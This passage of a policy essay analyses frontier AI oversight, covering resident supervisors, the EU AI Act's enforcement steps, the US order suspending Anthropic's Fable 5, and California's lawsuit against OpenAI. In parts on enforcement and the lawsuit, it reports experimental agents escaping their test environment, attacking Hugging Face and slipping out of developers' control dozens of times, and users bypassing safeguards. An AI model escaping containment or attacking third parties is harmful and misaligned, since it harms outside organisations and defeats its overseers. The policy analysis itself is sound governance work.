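Another reason for continuing access is that outsiders struggle to understand an institution as complex as a large bank from a standard report. A frontier developer may be even harder to understand, since its own researchers don't fully understand the models they train. Risks can also develop too quickly for periodic reviews to catch. A bank can go from sound to insolvent between two annual inspections, and an AI developer's riskiest moment may come during a training run or an experiment, when no product is due for review.

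The last two considerations determine whether a state can justify the cost of this supervision. The possible harm has to be very large, and there have to be few enough firms for each to have its own team of supervisors. Frontier AI easily meets the second condition today, because only a handful of American companies are at the frontier. If cheaper training brought many more companies to the frontier, the state would have to reserve close supervision for the leaders and watch the rest more lightly.

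This reasoning works backwards from existing regimes, which may not have been created for good reasons. Public fear of nuclear accidents probably contributed as much to the use of resident inspectors as any calculation of costs and benefits.

Frontier AI also lacks the kind of agreed risk measures that bank and nuclear supervisors have, which weakens the comparison. Bank supervisors have measures such as value at risk, which estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. Nuclear regulators have core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that damages the reactor's core. One response is that supervisors are better suited to this ignorance than fixed rules, because supervisors can change their questions as they learn, while fixed rules may measure the wrong thing. This is persuasive as a reason to gather information but less so as a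 reason to intervene, because a company ordered to halt a profitable project will ask which standard it has failed to meet.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal for federal examiners inside AI companies, calls for a common hazard scale. Government agencies would sort models into levels, as they already do with nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish it. Officials could write a scale in that time, but its levels would rest largely on expert judgement, and two experts could easily put the same model on different levels.

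### The developer as the thing to regulate

Many proposals for frontier AI, including the example Wills gives, decide whom to regulate by the computing power used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing that decision on characteristics of the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

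They argue that training compute has become a poor guide to danger. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to extra computation while it worked out an answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count computing power used to generate training data, or used on a run that failed and had to restart. Companies could use any ambiguity to stay just under the threshold. A law that applied only to models with known dangerous properties would instead give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

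Their point that some risks don't belong to any single model is more important for supervision. A rival state might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might own a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. A misaligned model that helps train other models or guard the company's network could pass its faults on to the rest of the company.

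Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with medicines and banking. A manufacturer's later actions seldom make a pill riskier once it has left the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A frontier system that millions of people use is more like a bank account, because its safety depends on the developer's daily work to fend off attacks.

A spending threshold has its own gap, because it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to match the leaders or obtained a stolen model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer revisions than a computing threshold, since the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. That is reasonable as long as frontier development stays expensive. They also consider a mixture, in which a powerful model brings its developer under the law and the duties then cover everything risky the developer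 does. This would suit supervisors, because they could follow a problem from one model to the next without asking each time whether the law applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be, so the duties under such a law could also be very light.

### Thirty-one open findings

Wills's third condition, that supervision could achieve its purpose, needs testing against a case in which supervisors failed despite having access and powers. One such case is Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors and collapsed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank.

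The bank's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, which gave customers good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

Supervisors saw much of this. In late 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity. In 2022 they criticised its board and risk management, lowered its rating for management and began preparing a memorandum of understanding. That November they issued a finding about how the bank modelled interest-rate risk and planned a further downgrade. The bank failed before they finished either the memorandum or the downgrade. On 9 March 2023 alone, customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

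Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and that when they did identify problems, they did too little to make sure the bank fixed them quickly. Some supervisory staff told the reviewers that changes in policy and culture had pressured them to collect more evidence before acting.

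This suggests that access alone does not ensure that supervisors act in time. The bank's supervisors had agreed-upon measures of risk and long experience, and the bank's problems were familiar, yet around sixteen months passed between the liquidity findings and the collapse. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time. Its supervisors would also have weaker evidence for each finding, so any pressure to be certain before acting would delay them more.

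However, we can't judge how often supervision works from one failure. When a supervisor persuades a bank to hold more cash, confidentiality rules keep the success secret, whereas failures become public. The Fed was also reviewing itself, though its review was critical.

American bank regulators have since made it harder for examiners to issue or escalate criticism of banks. In October 2026, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to scrap these recent policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. An AI supervisor could face the same pressure to limit criticism as soon as its findings began to delay releases.

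The NRC's table suggests a partial remedy, which is to decide in advance what happens when a finding stays open. Suppose supervisors find that a developer's test environment doesn't reliably contain its agents. The law could give the developer thirty days to fix it, then require the tests to stop unless a senior official extended the deadline and gave written reasons. The developer would then have a reason not to delay, and supervisors would not have to summon the courage to escalate each time. The rule would sometimes halt useful work over a mistaken finding, so developers would need a fast way to appeal.

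### Uncertainty, mission creep and secrets

Wills concedes that supervision can leave companies unsure how to comply, and that officials with wide discretion may act arbitrarily or block useful inventions. He regards the uncertainty as a consequence of flexibility. Supervisors can reduce it by starting with informal guidance, and companies that share information and respond to concerns can expect lighter treatment. But if two developers had the same fault, the more forthcoming one might then be treated more lightly, and the other would call that arbitrary. Publishing the reasons for major decisions would help both developers, but would sacrifice some confidentiality.

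Mission creep is the danger that a body set up to prevent catastrophes gradually takes on every complaint about AI. Wills would define the body's scope clearly from the start, have it concentrate on the most serious risks, and leave other harms to the regulators who already handle them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* limits examiners to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. The exclusion of business decisions will be hard to apply because some are also safety decisions, such as releasing a model two weeks early with some tests unfinished.

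Supervisors would also be worth hacking, because they would hold secrets from every leading developer. Wills calls for strong protection against leaks and attacks. One sensible precaution is for supervisors to inspect a model's parameters on the developer's premises and never take a copy away. That would protect the most valuable files but not the supervisors' own notes, which would be very useful to a criminal if they described an unfixed way to defeat a model's safeguards. Wills's remaining worry is regulatory capture, a risk that grows as supervisors work more closely with developers, even though that closeness is what makes supervision informative.

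Wills believes that careful design can control all these problems. This is plausible for secrecy and scope, which have concrete remedies. It is harder to judge for discretion, which lets good supervisors act early but also allows timid ones to wait.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would bring the United States closest to this model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced an outline of the bill on 19 November. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, and would leave states free to adopt stricter laws.

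According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft that followed would place evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or how fast it increases the resources used to develop them. This is similar in spirit to the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo's assets. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

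The draft meets Wills's description in most respects, since it places officials inside the company and gives them discretion over what the company may do. Its similarity to bank supervision will depend on what the evaluators do between tests. Evaluators who may attend meetings, read internal alarms and ask why a project has changed will be supervisors, but those who only run a set of tests whenever the company presents a model will be licensing examiners who work on site.

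The FRONTIER Act would give the government a less direct role. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others. That version set duties according to developer size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Like the MONITOR Act, the bill would leave evaluations to independent organisations, and it has no binding federal standards for them to test against.

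A government that relies on independent evaluators can start sooner and needs fewer experts of its own. But it learns mostly what the evaluators choose to report, and never gains the familiarity with a company that comes from seeing its staff every week. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors can find real faults, but a company that hires its own auditor has some influence over how thorough the audit is.

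The SAFE AI Act's weak point is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill became law, but the evaluators who would work inside the companies may not start for 18 months. In that case, the secretary would have no one inside the companies during that time to say when an order was needed.

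## Powers to correct, restrict or withdraw a released model

The AI Office might learn that a released model can guide a beginner through an attack on a water company. The developer may fix the problem as soon as it hears, but if it disputes the evidence or wants another month, the office can make people safer only if it has the power to act. Some laws give regulators information but little power to act on it. California's SB 53, for example, requires state officials to review incident reports but gives them no power to take a model off the market.

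### Persuasion first, with sanctions in reserve

The best-known account of how regulators should use their powers is the enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it moves up to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, revocation. Most cases should end near the base, and the regulator moves back down when the company starts to cooperate.

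Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to start with persuasion, partly because it takes fewer resources than punishment, which ties up staff in litigation. Punishing a company that meant to comply also teaches it to share less information and look for loopholes. But some companies will ignore a regulator that only ever persuades, so persuasion works best when companies know that harsher measures can follow. Regulators also need intermediate sanctions, because companies know that a regulator whose only sanction is closure will hardly ever use it over an ordinary breach.

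Frontier AI suits this approach in one respect, because a handful of developers deal with the same regulators repeatedly and so benefit from a reputation for cooperating. But the pyramid assumes that the regulator has time to see how a company responds before trying the next step. A regulator that suspects that a model makes mass-casualty attacks easier may not have that time, so it needs to be able to skip steps when the harm would be irreversible.

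### The AI Act's sequence for models

The AI Act gives the Commission a similar range of powers over general-purpose models, which it uses through the AI Office.

| Step | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or thinks a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category | The Commission may use the powers below to assess the matter |
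| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs information to assess compliance, or the panel makes a substantiated request | The provider must supply documents and answers by a set date |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert | The AI Office or independent experts test the model |
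| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission considers them "necessary and appropriate"; extra conditions apply to mitigation | The provider must comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider breaks the rules or obstructs one of the steps above, intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

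The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. Under Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the Commission's rules for the panel, an alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of members, or 31 experts when all 60 seats are filled. This keeps one member's worry from starting an inquiry, but it could delay an alert in an emergency. *Article 90* also requires an alert to give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can start asking questions without one.

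A request under *Article 91* must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they supply. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for not answering, even if the model later proved safe.

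*Article 92* lets the Commission request access to a model for an evaluation, either through an API (the interface customers' software uses to call the model) or by other appropriate technical means, including source code. Evaluators using an ordinary API would see roughly what a paying customer sees. They would need deeper access to test the model without its safeguards, and the article's wording seems broad enough to allow it.

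*Article 93* lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply, even though "request" sounds optional. It may request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but the list omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. To request better safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It doesn't have to meet that condition to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Read literally, the article oddly requires less groundwork for pulling a model from the market than for demanding better safeguards. A court would probably expect the measure to be proportionate to the risk, though, so the Commission would be wise to evaluate the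 model first in either case.

Before it requests information, access or measures, the AI Office may try to persuade the provider through what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk during the dialogue that precedes a request for measures, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This spares the company a formal order and the Commission the work of proving its case. But the risk can change after the case is closed. EU competition law, which has a similar procedure, lists circumstances in which the Commission can reopen a case, such as a material change in the facts. Article 93 has no such list, so the AI Office would do well to write review dates and reporting duties into the commitments.

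ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out the grounds for fines, which include denying the Commission access to a model. For a company with €50 billion of worldwide turnover, the ceiling would be €1.5 billion. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million, including start-ups with no revenue at all. For large companies, the ceiling may be too low to enforce a withdrawal by itself. If a company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, leaving for a year would cost it far more in sales than a single fine of 3%. The Commission would have to rely on the threat of further fines, the company's other business in Europe and the damage to its reputation.

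### What a provider can contest

A provider can dispute the facts, the legal basis or the severity of a measure. Article 94 gives it the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a decision and explain how to challenge it. It must normally hear the provider before deciding, allowing at least ten working days for this, but in urgent cases it can act at once and hear the provider afterwards. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

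The provider can then challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a provider that wanted to keep its model on the market during the case would have to persuade a judge to order a suspension. A frontier model could be obsolete before the court reached a judgment, so the ruling on suspension may in effect decide the case.

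### From the model to the product

Article 93 covers models, but many faults are in the product around the model. An agent may be dangerous because its developer let it spend money or delete files without asking, even if another product uses the same model harmlessly. Article 75 lets the AI Office deal with some of these products.

Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* describes the Commission's original plan for the 2026 amendments, under which the AI Office would have had power over a developer's own products only if the same provider had developed both the model and the system. The final law extends this power to the whole corporate group, so a developer usually can't move oversight of its chatbot to a national authority by putting the chatbot in a subsidiary.

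The AI Office alone can now trace a failure from the product to the model and decide where to fix it. If an assistant leaks customers' passwords, the cause might be the model's training or the way the product stores conversations. If separate regulators oversaw the model and the product, they could spend months disputing which was at fault. That risk remains for products that unrelated firms build on the model, because the AI Office can usually require changes only to the model in those cases.

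### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, the AI Office's approach had been very cooperative, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", to more than 30 providers, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The requests covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency, and most went to companies that had no informal contact with the office. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

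On 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day, a journalist asked the European Commission about the recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly linked recall to specific incidents before. Regnier did not threaten to recall any particular model, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have understood that he meant them.

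On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies. The Commission had asked them for information about the breaches, including whether any had affected organisations based in the EU. Three days later, Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, because the incidents had happened during testing.

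Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reported two days later, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission had, according to a spokesperson, "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. The companies might also raise a defence over timing, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the Act's duties already applied to providers but the Commission could not yet fine them.

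So far the Commission appears to be at the base of the enforcement pyramid, with a public reminder of the stronger powers at the top. Four months is too short to call it timid, especially while it is still establishing what happened. But the public doesn't yet know whether the Commission would order a measure that a leading developer opposed.

### Switching off a hosted model

The United States has already forced a frontier model off the market, though not under a law written for AI. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of its most powerful model at the time. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order arrived at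 5:21 that afternoon and that the company was removing both versions for every customer to ensure compliance.

Recall is technically easy when the developer runs the model on its own computers or those of a cloud company, because the developer can disable access for everyone at once. It can also turn off one feature, limit the model to certain customers or restore an earlier version. But the developer still has the model's parameters after a recall, and a withdrawal from the EU market would not by itself stop a company in California from using the model in its own research.

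In the Fable case, officials feared that hostile users could get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, nearly every new frontier model would have to be withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders couldn't compare its account with the government's evidence. But its general point is sound, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every such technique. A regulator therefore needs a threshold for how broad and how harmful a technique must be before the model has to be withdrawn.

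Anthropic supported giving the government a way to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The order seems to have skipped most of the steps in the pyramid. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. If that request came before the order, officials tried persuasion first but then went almost straight to the top.

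The government later let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that by then Anthropic had added a new classifier, a program that screens for attempts to exploit the model. It had also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious different ways of bypassing safeguards are. A severe sanction, or the wish to avoid another, can evidently produce commitments quickly. But outsiders cannot tell whether those commitments dealt with the danger that prompted the order, because the government never published a full account of that danger. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have had to give Anthropic its grounds.

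### Companies that depend on the model

A recall also affects companies that have built products on the model. Vercel, which offers developers access to many models through one service, had to suspend Fable 5 for all its users. It told them it didn't know "if or when" access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

Some products can switch to another model by changing one setting, but others can't do so safely because the replacement may respond differently to the same instructions or fail at a task that the first model handled well. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, warned companies to check their contracts, data rules and testing procedures before sending work to a substitute. It also told them to look for indirect uses, since a sales or coding tool might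 call the suspended model without its users knowing. In the EU, replacing the model underlying a high-risk system might also count as a substantial modification, and the provider would then need a new conformity assessment before using the substitute.

Dependence also weakens the threat of recall. If hospitals, banks and software companies all relied on one model, a regulator would hesitate to withdraw it except in an emergency, and its developer would know that. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this problem in regulators whose only sanction is too drastic to use. Article 93 helps by letting the Commission restrict a model as well as withdraw it. For example, the Commission could ask a developer to stop accepting new customers, or to stop the model from running code, while existing customers moved to an alternative.

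Developers and their customers could also prepare for a model's withdrawal. A provider of critical software might have to test a second model regularly and show that it could switch to that model within a few days. This would cost money, and the second model could have the same fault that led to the first one's withdrawal. But it would also protect against ordinary outages and make a regulator's threat to withdraw a model more believable.

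### Released weights

A developer cannot recall a model in the ordinary sense once its parameters (weights) have been published or stolen. The Act defines recall of an AI system as getting it back to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and does not define recall separately for models. A developer can do none of these things to a file on a stranger's computer.

The Commission could still reduce ordinary use of the model. It could ask the developer to remove the official download, and the companies that host copies might then follow. Large European businesses would probably stop using the model, as they wouldn't want to build on something the authorities had withdrawn. This would help if the model gives bad medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly, but it would do little about a criminal who already has a copy and wants it for its dangerous abilities. Someone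 may also have trained a copy further and renamed it, so that even honest users wouldn't know where it came from.

For the worst dangers, no later power can reverse the release of a model's weights, so the pyramid's top step is missing. A state that wants to control such models has to examine them before release. If it is too late for that, officials can warn the people who defend likely targets and help them prepare. If the model can find software flaws, for instance, they could use it to fix as many as possible before criminals find them.

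### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also go to court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger or interfere with the public at large. Both laws are far older than frontier AI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and ran them in an environment they could escape. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety measures.

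Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers unlawful. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. These steps may affect what a judge should order, but other laboratories' problems don't show that OpenAI took enough care with its own.

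The suit avoids two obstacles that regulators have faced. It does not depend on whether the models were on the market, which is the main difficulty in the EU, or on whether the attack met SB 53's threshold for a critical safety incident, which state officials said it did not. Courts can apply broad duties, such as the duty not to endanger the public, to conduct that nobody anticipated when the law was written.

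A lawsuit may also reveal information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Once a case is under way, each side can demand evidence from the other, and a judge can punish a refusal. But most of that evidence concerns the past, and the court may keep some of it secret.

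Slowness is a serious weakness of public nuisance suits. California's best-known case, against companies that had sold lead paint, began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the danger is urgent, but the state must first show that it is likely to win.

### What liability can replace

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares lawsuits with regulation. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Liability also saves money, since the state needs to examine only the cases where harm occurred. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

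Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, which is a good reason to make them pay for ordinary harms such as a hacked database or a wrongly emptied bank account. For these harms, liability could replace many detailed rules. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT seeks this kind of payment. It asks for damages as well as penalties, and relies partly on negligence and on strict liability, which can apply even when a company has been careful (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

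Liability gives much weaker protection against catastrophe. Anthropic was worth about $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round, and a severe pandemic could cost several times that. A company can't lose more than it has, so once damages exceed its worth, the prospect of even larger damages gives it no further reason to take care. Money also can't compensate the dead. If an attacker combined help from three models, a court might never work out which developer should pay.

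Victims of smaller harms have similar trouble proving their claims. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her, let alone which model it used. Monitoring and incident reports could give her evidence she would struggle to get alone, so oversight can make liability work better. Lawsuits can also help regulators by revealing failures that a company never reported.

A court order could also become a form of supervision. If Bonta wins, the judge might require OpenAI to contain its agents during tests and appoint someone to check that it does. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and its terms would reflect what the parties knew about containment at the time. If later models found a way around the required measures, someone would have to ask the judge for new ones.

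## Rules designed to be revised

Statutes go out of date just as court orders do. A legislature can wait for a rule to fail and then amend it, or it can arrange for revision when it first writes the rule. Scholars call the second approach planned adaptation. It requires a duty to collect evidence on how the rule is working, a date or event that triggers a review, and somebody with the power to change the rule. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference where specialists discussed applying the idea to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, fields where the first rules are also partly guesses.

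### Five programmes out of 32

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for examples in American regulation. They counted a programme only if the government had committed in advance to reassessing a policy from scratch and had made a systematic effort to gather new facts for the reassessment. Of the 32 initiatives they found, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, five qualified: the programmes for outdoor air quality, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

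The search was informal, so five in 32 isn't a reliable estimate of how common planned adaptation is, but the results do show how easily the idea fails in practice. McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the initiatives because they couldn't confirm that the initiatives had happened or had changed anything of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies changed rules without collecting evidence first, or collected evidence and changed nothing. The highway safety regulator, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

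The air-quality programme is the most developed of the five. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise research on a pollutant's health effects, an outside committee checks the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. By 2010 the agency had repeatedly missed the deadline and had begun several reviews only after lawsuits. Even so, the reviews had tightened some limits and relaxed others.

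For airborne particles, the reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. The original limit covered all suspended particles, because people had first worried about visible smoke. When studies linked the harm mainly to smaller particles, the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later set a limit for those under 2.5. If it could only have raised or lowered the original limit, it would have kept regulating all suspended particles together. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the reviews.

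Aircraft safety rules are revised in response to accidents rather than on a timetable. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes to the authorities that make the rules. Those authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, which number well over 10,000 across all forms of transport. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight and critics accused the aviation regulator and others of resisting the board's advice.

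All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. Outsiders such as Congress usually had to impose the arrangement, because agencies seldom volunteer to reopen their own decisions. McCray and colleagues point out that when everyone treats a rule as permanent, there is little reason to fund research on whether it works.

The record for ordinary reviews is no better. Bennear and Wiener (2021) report in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, yet progress has been slow. They blame this partly on a mismatch between the institutions that carry out reviews and the goals of those reviews, which may be to check that a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn lessons for future rules. For instance, an office that looks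 only for rules to abolish is unlikely to learn much about writing better ones.

*Adaptive Regulation* (2019), an earlier paper by the same authors, distinguishes discretionary from automatic adaptation. With discretionary adaptation, officials look at new evidence and decide what to do. With automatic adaptation, the rule specifies in advance how it will change when some measurement changes. Automatic rules are faster and harder to lobby against, but they can respond only to what their designers thought to measure.

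### Speed and legal force

Governments have many tools besides statutes, and these tools differ in detail and penalties as well as speed. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law but carry no penalty. The table compares the main tools, with examples from the AI Act where they exist.

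| Tool | Legal force | Who can change it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle in a statute | Binding, but vague | Regulators and courts can change how they apply it; only the legislature can change the words | A single decision can shift its meaning |
| Guidance | Usually not binding, but shows how the regulator will act | The regulator | Weeks or months |
| Code of practice | Voluntary; helps a company show compliance | Its drafters, subject to the Commission's assessment | About nine months for the 2025 code |
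| Technical standard | Voluntary; following an official one creates a presumption of compliance | Standards bodies | Often years |
| Delegated act | Binding | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting time, then three to six months for objections |
| Review clause | Requires officials to examine a rule, but not to change it | Whoever already has power over the rule | Every one to four years in the AI Act |
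| Sunset clause | Ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The legislature | Fixed in advance |
| New statute | Binding, and can change anything above | The legislature | 7.6 months for the 2026 amendments; about three years for the original Act |

A delegated act is a binding measure through which the Commission supplements a law or amends its less essential parts, using a power that the law gives it. The Commission can issue guidance without such a power. Its guidelines of July 2025 suggested 10²³ operations of training computation as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose, a figure that does not appear in the Act. The Commission published them two weeks before the duties for those models began. It could replace the figure quickly, but a court would be free to ignore the figure.

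Tools without binding force aren't always faster to produce than legislation. The Code of Practice took longer to write than EU legislators took to amend the Act. The Commission requested technical standards for high-risk systems in 2023, and they were still incomplete when the amendments passed. Standards bodies work by consensus among many companies and countries, which makes their standards widely acceptable but slow to produce.

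Sunset clauses force a decision, but they favour the side that wants no rule, which only has to block renewal. The AI Act reverses this default for the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts. Those powers last five years and then renew automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects.

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues propose starting with binding principles and having regulators turn more of them into rules as knowledge improves. A principle might require developers to make their systems safe and secure, while a rule might require them to test for specified dangerous capabilities by a specified method. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and can encourage companies to comply without thinking about safety. Schuett and colleagues think principles suit frontier AI for now because its risks are poorly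 understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to improve them. They would have regulators closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and would urgently build up the regulators' expertise.

The argument depends heavily on that close oversight. If a regulator can't judge whether a company's tests are adequate, a duty to test adequately lets the company decide what is adequate. Developers may also resist the move to specific rules once they are used to choosing their own methods. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to report each year on which practices are mature enough to become rules. For general-purpose models, the AI Act and its code roughly follow the proposed order.

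### The number in Article 51

Article 51 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also sets a numerical threshold. A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark performance or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

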